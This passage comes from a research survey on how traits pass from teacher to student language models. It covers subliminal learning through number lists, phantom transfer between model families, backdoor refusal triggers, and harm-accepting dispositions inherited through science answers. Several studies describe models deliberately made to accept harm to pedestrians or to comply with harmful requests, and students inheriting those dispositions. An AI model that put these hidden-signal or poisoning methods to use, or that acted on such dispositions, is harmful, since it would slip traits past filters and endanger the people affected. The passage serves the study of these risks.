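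For politics, the base model should be one whose pretraining text is older than ChatGPT, such as the first LLaMA, so that pretraining could not have supplied ChatGPT's answers. The researchers would need to measure the leaning of each set of answers as well as of each student, because the human writers may lean left too. They would also need free-text answers and reversed statements, so that a student could not score as left-wing merely by agreeing or hedging. The explanations then predict different results:

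| Main source of the leaning | Student taught by people | Student taught by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's text | Changes little | Moves towards ChatGPT, issue by issue |
| Pretraining data | Leans left | Leans left by about as much |
| Harmless and honest answers from any author | Leans left if the people followed similar guidelines | Leans left |

A third student, taught by Grok 4.1, would help separate the first explanation from the other two. If this student moved to the right of the others on the same requests, its teacher's text would be the cause. A second version of the test could leave out every political request to see whether answers on unrelated subjects also pass on the leaning.

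## Traits passed on by data that never mentions them

Training on a dataset with every political request removed could still change a student model's politics. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a preference from text with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the best-known experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and another copy of the model began to prefer owls after training on the lists.

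In most experiments, data that never mentions a trait passes it on strongly only when teacher and student start from the same model, and ChatGPT's imitators started from different models than ChatGPT did. If the effect were strong between any two models, deleting a chatbot's refusals and disclaimers from a dataset would be a poor defence against inheriting its dispositions.

### The number experiment

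The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers give a model a hidden instruction. The example in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) begins, "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. This teacher continues short lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. They train a control copy on lists that the model wrote with no such instruction.
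5. They ask both copies about their favourite animal.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment on small open models, with 10,000 lists per teacher, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service behind the original study's main results. The effect appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B. They then replaced the animals with actors and politicians. After training on lists by a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. Yet a classifier could barely tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.50.

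The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Even Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured those animals. About half of its answers in the animal test were no longer plain animal names, so the training had disturbed more than one preference. Lists of chess moves also passed on preferences, but less strongly than lists of numbers did.

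### The gradient argument

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a mathematical argument about teacher and student models that start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) sets out much of this argument in plain equations. It is easiest to follow in a simplified case where the student learns to match the teacher's output scores directly.

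Let *θ*<sub>0</sub> be the weights of the original model. Giving the teacher its preference moves the weights a small distance *ε* in some direction *Δ*, so the teacher's weights are *θ*<sub>0</sub> + *εΔ*. The student starts at *θ*<sub>0</sub>.

1. On any prompt, the teacher's scores differ from the original model's by about *εJΔ*. Here *J* is a table of how much each score changes when each weight changes.
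2. Training reduces the squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's. With a step size of *η*, the first update changes the student's weights by *δ* = *ηεJ*<sup>T</sup>*JΔ*.
3. Multiplying this update by the teacher's direction shows whether the student is moving the same way:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's update never points away from the teacher, even if the prompt is only a list of numbers. Moving the weights along *Δ* made the teacher prefer owls, so the part of the student's update along *Δ* pushes the student towards the same preference.

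If the student starts from a different model, its table *J* differs from the teacher's, so the two no longer combine into a square and nothing makes the update favour owls.

The argument applies only to one small update and doesn't establish how large the preference will become. The rest of the update can also reduce the preference, which may be why preferences for some animals fail to transfer. Real students train for many steps, usually on only the tokens that the teacher picked. Hatami and colleagues found a modest effect when they tried the experiment on models that read images. Their teachers counted shapes in a picture and wrote numbers from a range set by the count. Students of the biased teachers chose the favoured animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than the controls did.

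Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the hidden instruction acts much like adding a single direction to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost nothing passed to the student. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the direction did not change the model's stated favourite, and preferences for these animals did not transfer either.

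This also helps explain why transfer between models usually fails. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own direction for a trait to the model, it became worse at predicting number lists that Qwen had written with the same trait. An OLMo student trained on those lists would therefore not get better at predicting them by learning the direction.

### How much depends on a shared start

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between models with a skill instead of a preference. The researchers trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in a string of words, then had it answer unrelated Alpaca requests. A fresh copy of the same Qwen model went from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter counting after training on those answers. Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on the same answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Direct training on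 letter counting raised Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open base models available in several versions. The versions differ in their initial random weights, their pretraining data or the order of that data. The researchers ran the number experiment thousands of times and counted how often a student gave the favoured animal a higher probability than any control student did:

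| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

All five rates are well above chance, so some transfer occurs between separately trained models, though it is usually tiny. A few runs showed much larger gains, but the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, and the researchers mainly tested animal preferences.

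The same experiments contradict two narrower claims about the effect. Blank and colleagues concluded that it needs an adaptive optimiser, which rescales the update for each weight. The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in Pythia without an adaptive optimiser or LoRA.

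### Divergence tokens

Two teachers with different preferences write mostly the same numbers. In a made-up example, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one might both continue a list with 550 and 612 before one chose 287 and the other 301. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "divergence token" for a position where the two teachers would choose different next tokens given the same preceding text.

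Except at the divergence tokens, the student would see the same token whichever teacher had written the list. Schrodi and colleagues therefore left the divergence tokens out of the loss, which largely stopped the preference from passing to the student. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers, and Schrodi and colleagues did so by paraphrasing the text.

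In some models, the signal may be largely a slight excess of certain numbers. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists had no meaningful order, but they kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

### A disposition carried by science answers

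In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied a trait that matters more than a favourite animal, using answers of the kind developers actually collect. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, each ending in a decision. One version learnt to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of its task, and the other learnt to avoid it.

In the ManagerBench test, a model manages an operation and has to choose between its goal and people's safety. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of the test's scenarios and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%, compared with 50.6% for the original model. All three scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

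The teachers then answered questions in science and general reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and took one correct answer from each. The datasets had identical questions and no harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen trained three smaller models on them: Qwen2.5-7B, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B.

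All three students avoided harm more often after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher than after learning from the harm-accepting one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 58.7% and 31.0% of scenarios, a gap of 27.7 points. The gap was 23.5 points for Granite and smaller for Ministral. Granite's result is better evidence of transfer between model families, because Qwen2.5-7B is from the same family as the teacher. But none of the students could have shared the teacher's starting weights, because they were all much smaller.

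In one scenario, a model running a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly because other companies had done so. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safer routes, citing a duty to minimise harm.

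The students of the harm-avoiding teacher seem to have become more cautious in general, not just better at protecting people. They also chose the practical option less often in ManagerBench scenarios where only property was at risk.

### Masking, rewriting and repair

To find what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen marked every position where one teacher had written a word that the other would not have chosen. These divergence tokens made up about 2% of the answers and were mostly ordinary words. The harm-accepting teacher's included "spread", "how" and "rather", and the harm-avoiding teacher's included "hold" and "outcome". The researchers then trained new students without those positions. As a check, they trained others without the same number of randomly chosen positions:

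| Student | Positions left out | Harm avoided, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoided, harm-accepting teacher | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

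Leaving out the divergence tokens reduced the gap by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite, without significantly changing accuracy on science questions. A small share of the tokens therefore carried much of the disposition. But most of the gap remained in Qwen, whereas leaving out these tokens had nearly stopped transfer through number lists, so science answers evidently carry the disposition in other ways too.

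Paraphrasing the teachers' answers did not remove the trait. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained students rewrite the answers, then trained all three on each rewritten set. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. The gap ranged from 3.7 points when Ministral was both rewriter and student to 26.5 when Granite rewrote the answers for Qwen. In one analysis, about two thirds of the words that had marked a divergence between the teachers still did so after rewriting, so paraphrasing was a weaker test than it sounds.

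Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which avoided harm in 21.2% and 48.0% of scenarios. These teachers differed nearly as much as the Qwen ones, but the difference passed to students much less reliably, and the researchers did not find out why. Ministral students came out in the expected order with smaller gaps, Qwen2.5-7B students were only partly in order, and Granite students barely differed.

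The students also showed no consistent difference in how often they refused harmful requests on two standard tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. This is only weak evidence that refusals can't pass through science answers, because the teachers hardly differed on those tests either. The two Qwen teachers complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of HarmBench's requests.

Tang and Yen then tried to repair the students of the harm-accepting teacher, using students of the original Qwen3-32B for comparison. Training on pairs of safer and less safe answers raised harm avoidance in all of them. But the gap between the two Qwen2.5-7B students shrank only from 14.6 points to 12.8, while the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 16.6 to 7.0. Preference pairs written specifically for this kind of decision did no better at closing the gap. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data reduced harm avoidance to less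 than 8% of scenarios for every student.

After repair with general preference training, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 65.5% of scenarios, more than the comparison student did before any repair. A developer could therefore bring such a model up to a chosen standard without removing everything it had inherited.

### Text and token probabilities

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared how two hidden traits transfer when a student model is trained on a teacher's text and when it is trained on the teacher's token probabilities. One trait was knowledge the teacher gained from training on a benchmark. The other was a backdoor that made the teacher refuse requests containing a particular trigger and behave normally otherwise.

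They trained four Qwen and Gemma students, each from its teacher's own family, on 3,000 examples that involved neither the benchmark nor the trigger. The examples were either number lists or answers to ordinary questions. The scores below are averages over the four students, and the last column is for the trigger that transferred best:

| Training | GPQA score | Refusals when the trigger is present |
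|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Number lists, text alone | 29.4% | 1.1% |
| Number lists, token probabilities | 28.2% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary answers, text alone | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary answers, token probabilities | 31.1% | 57.5% |

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that distillation is selective. Benchmark knowledge affects a teacher's output broadly, so it leaves traces in any text the teacher generates. A backdoor barely changes the output until its trigger appears, so a student learns almost nothing about it from ordinary text, though the teacher's full output probabilities can reveal it.

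The GPQA results are weak evidence for the first half of this conclusion. Guessing gives about 25%, and the students started close to that. One student gained 3.5 points from the benchmark-trained teacher's number lists, but it also gained 2.0 points from lists by a teacher with no such training. ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, provides stronger evidence. The same student's score rose from 50.0% to 56.3% with the benchmark-trained teacher's lists and fell to 47.4% with the ordinary teacher's. Most of these results come from a single training run.

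A conditional habit can pass through text alone if there is enough of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to switch to French under a certain condition. A copy of the same base model partly learnt the habit from about 90,000 number lists with token probabilities. Another copy, trained only on the text, needed 4.5 million lists and at best switched to French in 17.0% of the relevant cases. Mansurov and colleagues' 3,000 examples were probably far too few to show such an effect.

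Token probabilities made a similar difference when the trait was a new skill. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. They then trained a copy of the original model on unrelated text written by this teacher model. When the training data included the teacher's token probabilities, the copy's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. With text alone, they accounted for none, although the copy did learn to answer in the right format.

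Training a student on the teacher's token probabilities also seems to reduce the need for both to start from the same model. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This happened partly because the teacher's probabilities included one for the word "bear" at every position, even though the training text never mentioned bears. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation in a related test, most of the transfer disappeared.

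Tang and Yen found that a teacher model can pass on a disposition without writing any of the answers. In this version of *Imprinting*, the students wrote their own answers and a Qwen3-32B teacher only scored them, using its token probabilities. Granite avoided harm in 42.5% of scenarios when the harm-avoiding teacher scored its answers and in 33.4% when the harm-accepting teacher did. The gap for Qwen2.5-7B was slightly smaller, at 7.4 points.

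### Phantom transfer between model families

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reported the clearest case of a preference crossing between model families through text alone. The teacher models were told to favour a subject such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and gave short answers to everyday Alpaca requests. The researchers removed answers with detectable references to the subject, but student models from other families trained on the rest still came to favour it. For instance, a preference passed from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

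A likely explanation is that the answers were more related to the subject than they looked. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) compared the average meaning of a whole dataset with that of neutral answers to the same requests, then listed the words closest to the difference. For GPT-4.1's answers with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom, these words included "telly" and "bloke". For Gemma's, they included "antiques" and "vintage". Thousands of answers were slightly skewed towards the preference, though no single one revealed it.

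Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations in pretraining, so a student from another model family can respond to the same hints. This fits their finding that transfer was stronger from open-ended requests, which allow more variation in the teacher's wording. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that transfer across models is possible when the requests cover a wide range of subjects. OLMo-3 calls itself Claude after training on answers from Claude that never mention its name, probably for a similar reason.

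Phantom transfer therefore seems to depend on associations that most models share, whereas transfer through number lists depends mainly on details of one model's weights. The transfer in *Imprinting* probably involves both. The disposition survived paraphrasing and passed to other model families, which suggests that faint differences in meaning carried it, but its strength varied a lot between pairs of models.

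### What ChatGPT's imitators could inherit this way

An imitator built on LLaMA neither shared ChatGPT's starting weights nor had access to its token probabilities, the two conditions that most strengthen hidden transfer. Cloud and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on number lists from GPT-4.1 did not pick up GPT-4.1's preference for owls. Alpaca and Vicuna therefore probably inherited little from ChatGPT or its relatives in this way.

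Traits could more plausibly be passed on through faint differences in meaning. Many of ShareGPT's conversations probably asked for help with writing, which leaves a chatbot free to choose its words. General caution or a political leaning could influence such answers without appearing as an opinion in any of them. Developers who deleted refusals and "As an AI" from their datasets may therefore have removed the most visible examples of a habit but kept some of the disposition behind it.

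Nobody has measured this kind of transfer between ChatGPT and a base model that predates it. The controlled experiments made transfer easier to detect than it would be in practice. Tang and Yen compared two teachers they had deliberately made different, and Draganov and colleagues explicitly instructed their teachers to favour a subject. In CTGT's test, GPT-OSS did not acquire DeepSeek's censorship through financial reasoning, though the test used very little text.

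Most of the traits that imitators visibly share with ChatGPT can also be explained without hidden transfer, because the answers they were trained on repeatedly contained the lists, disclaimers, refusals and claims to be an OpenAI model. Hidden transfer matters mainly for traits that remain after a developer has filtered out the obvious examples.

This effect matters more to companies that train new versions of a model on the output of earlier ones, because those models often share a starting point. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two chat models' tendency to refuse by varying amounts, then trained fresh copies on the weakened models' answers to harmless requests. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for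 a control. Llama 2 was more resistant. Its student complied with only 5% when the teacher complied with 45%, but with 33% when the teacher complied with 97%.

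## Comparing how strongly different traits are inherited

The experiments on style, skill, refusals and hidden preferences used different tests, so their raw scores are not comparable. The inheritance ratio introduced with CTGT's censorship test puts them on one scale. If *b* is the student's score before training, *s* its score afterwards and *t* the teacher's score, the ratio is

$$r = \frac{s - b}{t - b}$$

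As before, 0 means no change and 1 means a complete copy. König and colleagues used almost the same measure for their weakened chat models, but with a control student's score instead of the untrained model's. At the strongest setting, their "transfer ratio" was 0.32 for Llama 2 and 0.61 for Qwen2.5.

The ratios below are new calculations from the studies' published scores. The figures for style and Natural Questions come from Gudibande and colleagues, those for harm avoidance from Tang and Yen, those for censorship from Yu and colleagues, those for mathematics from Muennighoff and colleagues, those for websites from Lù and Reddy, and those for MMLU from Wang and colleagues. For harm avoidance, the ratio is the gap between the two students divided by the gap between their two teachers, so the starting point is 0.

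| Trait | Training text | Before | Student | Teacher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 57% | 98% | 98% | 1.00 |
| Lists where ChatGPT uses them | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 13% | 81% | 83% | 0.97 |
| Correlation in length | Broad ChatGPT conversations | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Harm avoidance, Qwen2.5-7B | Science and reasoning answers | 0 | 27.7 | 31.4 | 0.88 |
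| Summary paragraphs | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 2% | 48% | 55% | 0.87 |
| Word overlap | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 0.77 |
| Harm avoidance, Granite-4.1-8B | Science and reasoning answers | 0 | 23.5 | 31.4 | 0.75 |
| Contest mathematics | 1,000 worked solutions | 26.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.70 |
| Natural Questions, 13B | 6,000 similar questions | 20% | 27% | 31% | 0.64 |
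| New tasks on familiar websites | 2,322 records of web tasks | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 0.52 |
| MMLU | ShareGPT conversations | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 0.27 |
| Political censorship | Financial reasoning | 0.43 | −1.39 | 45.45 | −0.04 |
| Natural Questions, 13B | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 20% | 15% | 31% | −0.45 |

Style is among the most strongly inherited traits and broad knowledge among the least, as expected from the imitation gap. Skills taught with targeted examples fall in between. The training text never mentioned harm avoidance or censorship, yet the models inherited harm avoidance strongly and censorship not at all.

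### How far to trust the ratios

For all the style measures, the teacher's score is a rough upper bound taken from ChatGPT's second answers. The ratio for tone could barely exceed 1.00, because 98% of ChatGPT's own answers counted as authoritative. The imitator scored 99% after only 20 million tokens, which gives a ratio of 1.02, but the excess over 1.00 is surely noise.

The traits are also measured on different scales. Ten more points for lists can't be equated with 0.1 more correlation in length, so the small difference between 0.97 for lists and 0.88 for harm avoidance doesn't justify ranking lists higher. But the difference between 0.97 and −0.45 is large enough to be meaningful.

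Ratios become erratic when the teacher barely differs from the starting point. At König and colleagues' mildest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with one more harmful request in 100 than before, and its student with one more than the control, so a change of one answer in each model produced a ratio of 1.00.

The figures for harm avoidance have a milder version of this problem. Tang and Yen also trained students on the original Qwen3-32B's answers, so the two directions can be measured separately. Students of the harm-accepting teacher moved 0.57 times (Qwen2.5-7B) and 0.65 times (Granite) as far as their teacher had. For the harm-avoiding teacher, the ratios are 2.30 and 1.20, because that teacher had moved only 5.7 points and its students moved further. The 0.88 and 0.75 in the table combine this overshoot with the partial transfer from the harm-accepting teacher.

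The ratio also depends on the teacher, student and data. With the same 6,000 questions, it was 0.64 for LLaMA-13B and 0.36 for LLaMA-7B. Tang and Yen's Granite students barely differed with Mistral teachers, even though those teachers differed by 26.8 points, so a ratio from that experiment would be close to 0 instead of 0.75. Most rows are each based on a single study. The table omits inherited names and political leanings because the published figures rarely include the teacher's score on the same questions.

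### Three conditions for strong inheritance

A student model might inherit a trait strongly when most training examples show it, when the model can already perform it, or when later training does not counteract it. Each condition explains only some of the results.

How often a stylistic trait appears in the training text explains well how strongly a student inherits it. After 20 million tokens, the imitator had fully acquired the tone that nearly all of ChatGPT's answers share, but the ratio for lists, which only some answers contain, was 0.53. However, a student can learn a rarer trait quickly if the examples are narrow enough, as happened with R1's stock answers about Taiwan when they made up 1% of a dataset. Frequency also does not guarantee that a trait is inherited. Most of ChatGPT's answers are probably accurate, but accuracy is not a single pattern that a student can copy.

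Harm avoidance is the clearest exception in the table, since no science answer displayed it. The disposition also appeared outside the original test, on PropensityBench, where a safe tool keeps failing and a harmful one is available. Tang and Yen's students chose the harmful tool more often when their teacher was harm-accepting than when it was harm-avoiding. This held for both Qwen and Granite under all six kinds of pressure when the tool's name made the harm obvious, but less consistently when the name sounded harmless.

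In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026), the researchers trained students on filtered records of a biased agent's actions. Those actions were on average less consequential than an ordinary agent's, so copying them should have made the students more cautious, not less. The biased agent also wrote very short plans, but so did control teachers, whose students stayed near the baseline in longer tasks. The filtering may have passed on some of the bias. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased agent's runs and almost none of the controls', so the mix of remaining tasks differed even where each record looked harmless.

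A student's existing abilities explain why style needs so little training. LLaMA could already write a list or a refusal, but it did not know many of the answers in Natural Questions. Existing ability does not guarantee that a student will inherit a trait, however. GPT-OSS can surely write an evasive answer about Tiananmen, but training on financial problems moved it no closer to DeepSeek's censorship. Prior ability is not strictly necessary either, since Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama-3 about events that happened after its pretraining.

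This condition is also hard to apply to skills. A model that solves 27% of contest problems may lack the ability to solve more, or may have it and rarely use it. Researchers often infer that an ability was already present because a little training brought it out, which makes the explanation close to circular.

The table has little evidence on how well further training can counter inherited traits, because few of these experiments continued after the student had learnt from its teacher. Developers can almost eliminate an inherited name by training on examples of the right one, as happened with the tuned Qwen2.5 models. Harm avoidance was harder to change, and preference training barely narrowed the gap between the Qwen students in Tang and Yen's study.

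A student's earlier training may matter just as much. König and colleagues' Llama 2 student had a ratio of only 0.07 when its teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests, while Qwen's ratio was already 0.32 when its teacher complied with 23%. The researchers suggest that Llama 2's original safety training was harder to undo, though they did not vary that training to test this.

### Safeguards that copy poorly

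Refusals are easy to copy because their wording appears in the training text. A safeguard that matters only in unusual cases may give a student model much less to learn from.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied debiasing, which here means stopping a model from relying on shortcuts, not removing prejudice. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background but then fail on a gull photographed on land. They applied eight debiasing methods to models of several sizes and trained smaller students to match the debiased teachers' output scores. They tested every model on ordinary examples and on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

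The students generally relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did. Debiasing transferred best between models of similar size, and a larger teacher did not reliably help. In one comparison without debiasing, a larger teacher widened the smallest student's accuracy gap between ordinary and difficult examples from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Compared with debiasing small models directly, distillation improved their accuracy on ordinary examples but hardly changed it on difficult ones.

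These students were trained on the teacher's full output scores, which contain far more information than an imitator of ChatGPT gets from text, so missing information is probably not the whole problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest that students amplify whatever bias remains in the teacher, and that small models lack the capacity to imitate much larger ones. They propose better training examples, repeated distillation and starting the student from the teacher's weights. Their evidence comes from language and image models much older than today's chatbots, and the results varied between debiasing methods. Some students got difficult examples right that their teachers got wrong.

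Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, similarly argue that a student can predict text nearly as well as its teacher but do worse on truthfulness and ethical judgment. They suspect that the training text contains too few relevant examples and that a small student favours the most common patterns. Their experiments mainly test a repair, so they offer little direct evidence of how much students lose. In small GPT-2 students, the repair improved the ethics measure by 5% to 9% and the truthfulness measure by 2% to 5%, while worsening perplexity by at most 1.6%.

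### Copies of copies

An imitation model can become a teacher in turn. Suppose that every student starts from the same base model, learns only from the model before it and has the same inheritance ratio *r*. If *x<sub>n</sub>* is the score after *n* copies, then

$$x_n - b = r\,(x_{n-1} - b) = r^n\,(x_0 - b)$$

With a ratio of 0.95, 77% of the original difference remains after five copies, compared with 8% for a ratio of 0.6. The share remaining for the first trait is about 1.6 times that of the second after one copy, and almost ten times after five.

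Real lineages rarely meet these assumptions. Developers mix text from several teachers, which can dilute a trait or renew it. If each student took half its text from the previous model and half from the original teacher, and the effects added in proportion, a trait with a ratio of 0.6 would settle at about 43% instead of falling to 8% after five copies. If the other half came instead from people whose answers matched the base model on that trait, only 0.2% would remain after five copies. Filtering can remove a trait at any step, and new post-training can restore or replace it.

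In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the number-list experiment for ten generations in three separate chains. Each chain began with a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to prefer owls, and every later generation used a fresh copy of the model. When asked about a choice of animal, the original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers and the tenth-generation students in 21.1%. The unmodified model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

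A constant ratio of 0.556 would have left 0.3% after ten generations. Instead, the average ratio per step rose to 0.86 between generations one and five and to 0.93 between five and ten. The first step was unusual because the original teachers had trained on text about owls, while every later model trained on numbers. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would eventually disappear.

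A trait can also persist in a model without appearing in its answers. When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default hidden instruction, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. Adding that shift to the untouched model made it mention owls in 19% of its answers at the strongest setting, even without the instruction.

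These chains probably overstate how reliably the preference survives. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because much of their output passed the numbers-only filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so its first student had little to train on and did not pick up the preference.

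In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied seven traits that the training text displayed openly, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a mystical tone they call "bliss". Each cycle trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's answers to everyday dilemmas. The traits mostly faded or held steady. With 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant, which corresponds to a ratio close to 1 between successive models. With enough data, traits could last at least 20 cycles.

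Traits rarely grew stronger in this kind of training. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed clear growth. Small changes could reverse the result. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had 24 examples but fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle when it had 26. Growth also tended to ruin the writing, and one model that scored near the maximum for optimism answered mostly in emojis.

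Preference training was the exception. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained models to prefer the latest model's answers to the original's. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the latest weights, but mostly stopped growing when every cycle restarted from the original model. Continuing from the latest weights resembles a company repeatedly updating its own chatbot more than a rival imitating it.

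### Model family trees

Most real model families branch. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which models developers had made from others. It compared the models' descriptions, including licence, languages and intended task, and found that related models were more alike than random pairs.

Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than either was to the parent. Random changes would have left each model closer to the parent than to the other. Developers probably tend to change models in the same directions, such as towards English and more permissive licences. The licence changed in 15% of steps from parent to child and the task in 23%. Descriptions also shrank to about half their length. Two models may therefore resemble each other because their developers made the same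 changes, even without a common teacher.

Laufer and colleagues measured models' descriptions rather than their behaviour. Their family trees follow weights, not training text, so Vicuna would appear as a descendant of LLaMA with no link to ChatGPT. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared the outputs of 18 image generators with known ancestry. The distance between two models' output fingerprints correlated at 0.46 with their distance in the family tree. Ancestry evidently affects a model's outputs, but much of the variation has other causes.

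### Whether models are becoming more alike

If ChatGPT's traits had kept spreading, models from different companies should have become more similar. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 did show this trend. The researchers asked the models for unusual uses of everyday objects and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average distance between answers from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, where 0 means identical embeddings. On 100 more varied requests, the distance fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32.

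*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had already found that different model families gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes with long identical passages. Neither result shows that copying was the cause. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for distillation, shared training data or common training methods.

The trend also depends on what researchers measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied 25 measures to five families of open models, using one release from each family per year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between embeddings fell by 10% and differences in the use of lists fell by 40%, but differences in opening phrases grew by 85% and in closing phrases by 169%. The models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly.

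Sentence-by-sentence comparison also showed growing differences in content, and it matched people's judgments of meaning better than whole-answer embeddings did (correlations of 0.61 and 0.42, respectively). Embeddings alone therefore exaggerate the convergence. Stock openings and closings should be among the easiest traits to copy, so their divergence is good evidence that no single chatbot's style came to dominate these model families after 2024. This evidence does not apply to 2023, when models imitated ChatGPT most directly.

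Qiu and colleagues also followed two models through post-training. Distinctive conventions appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages widened the differences in headings, openings and closings. Developers can evidently give a model its own style even as the general content of its answers becomes more like that of other models.

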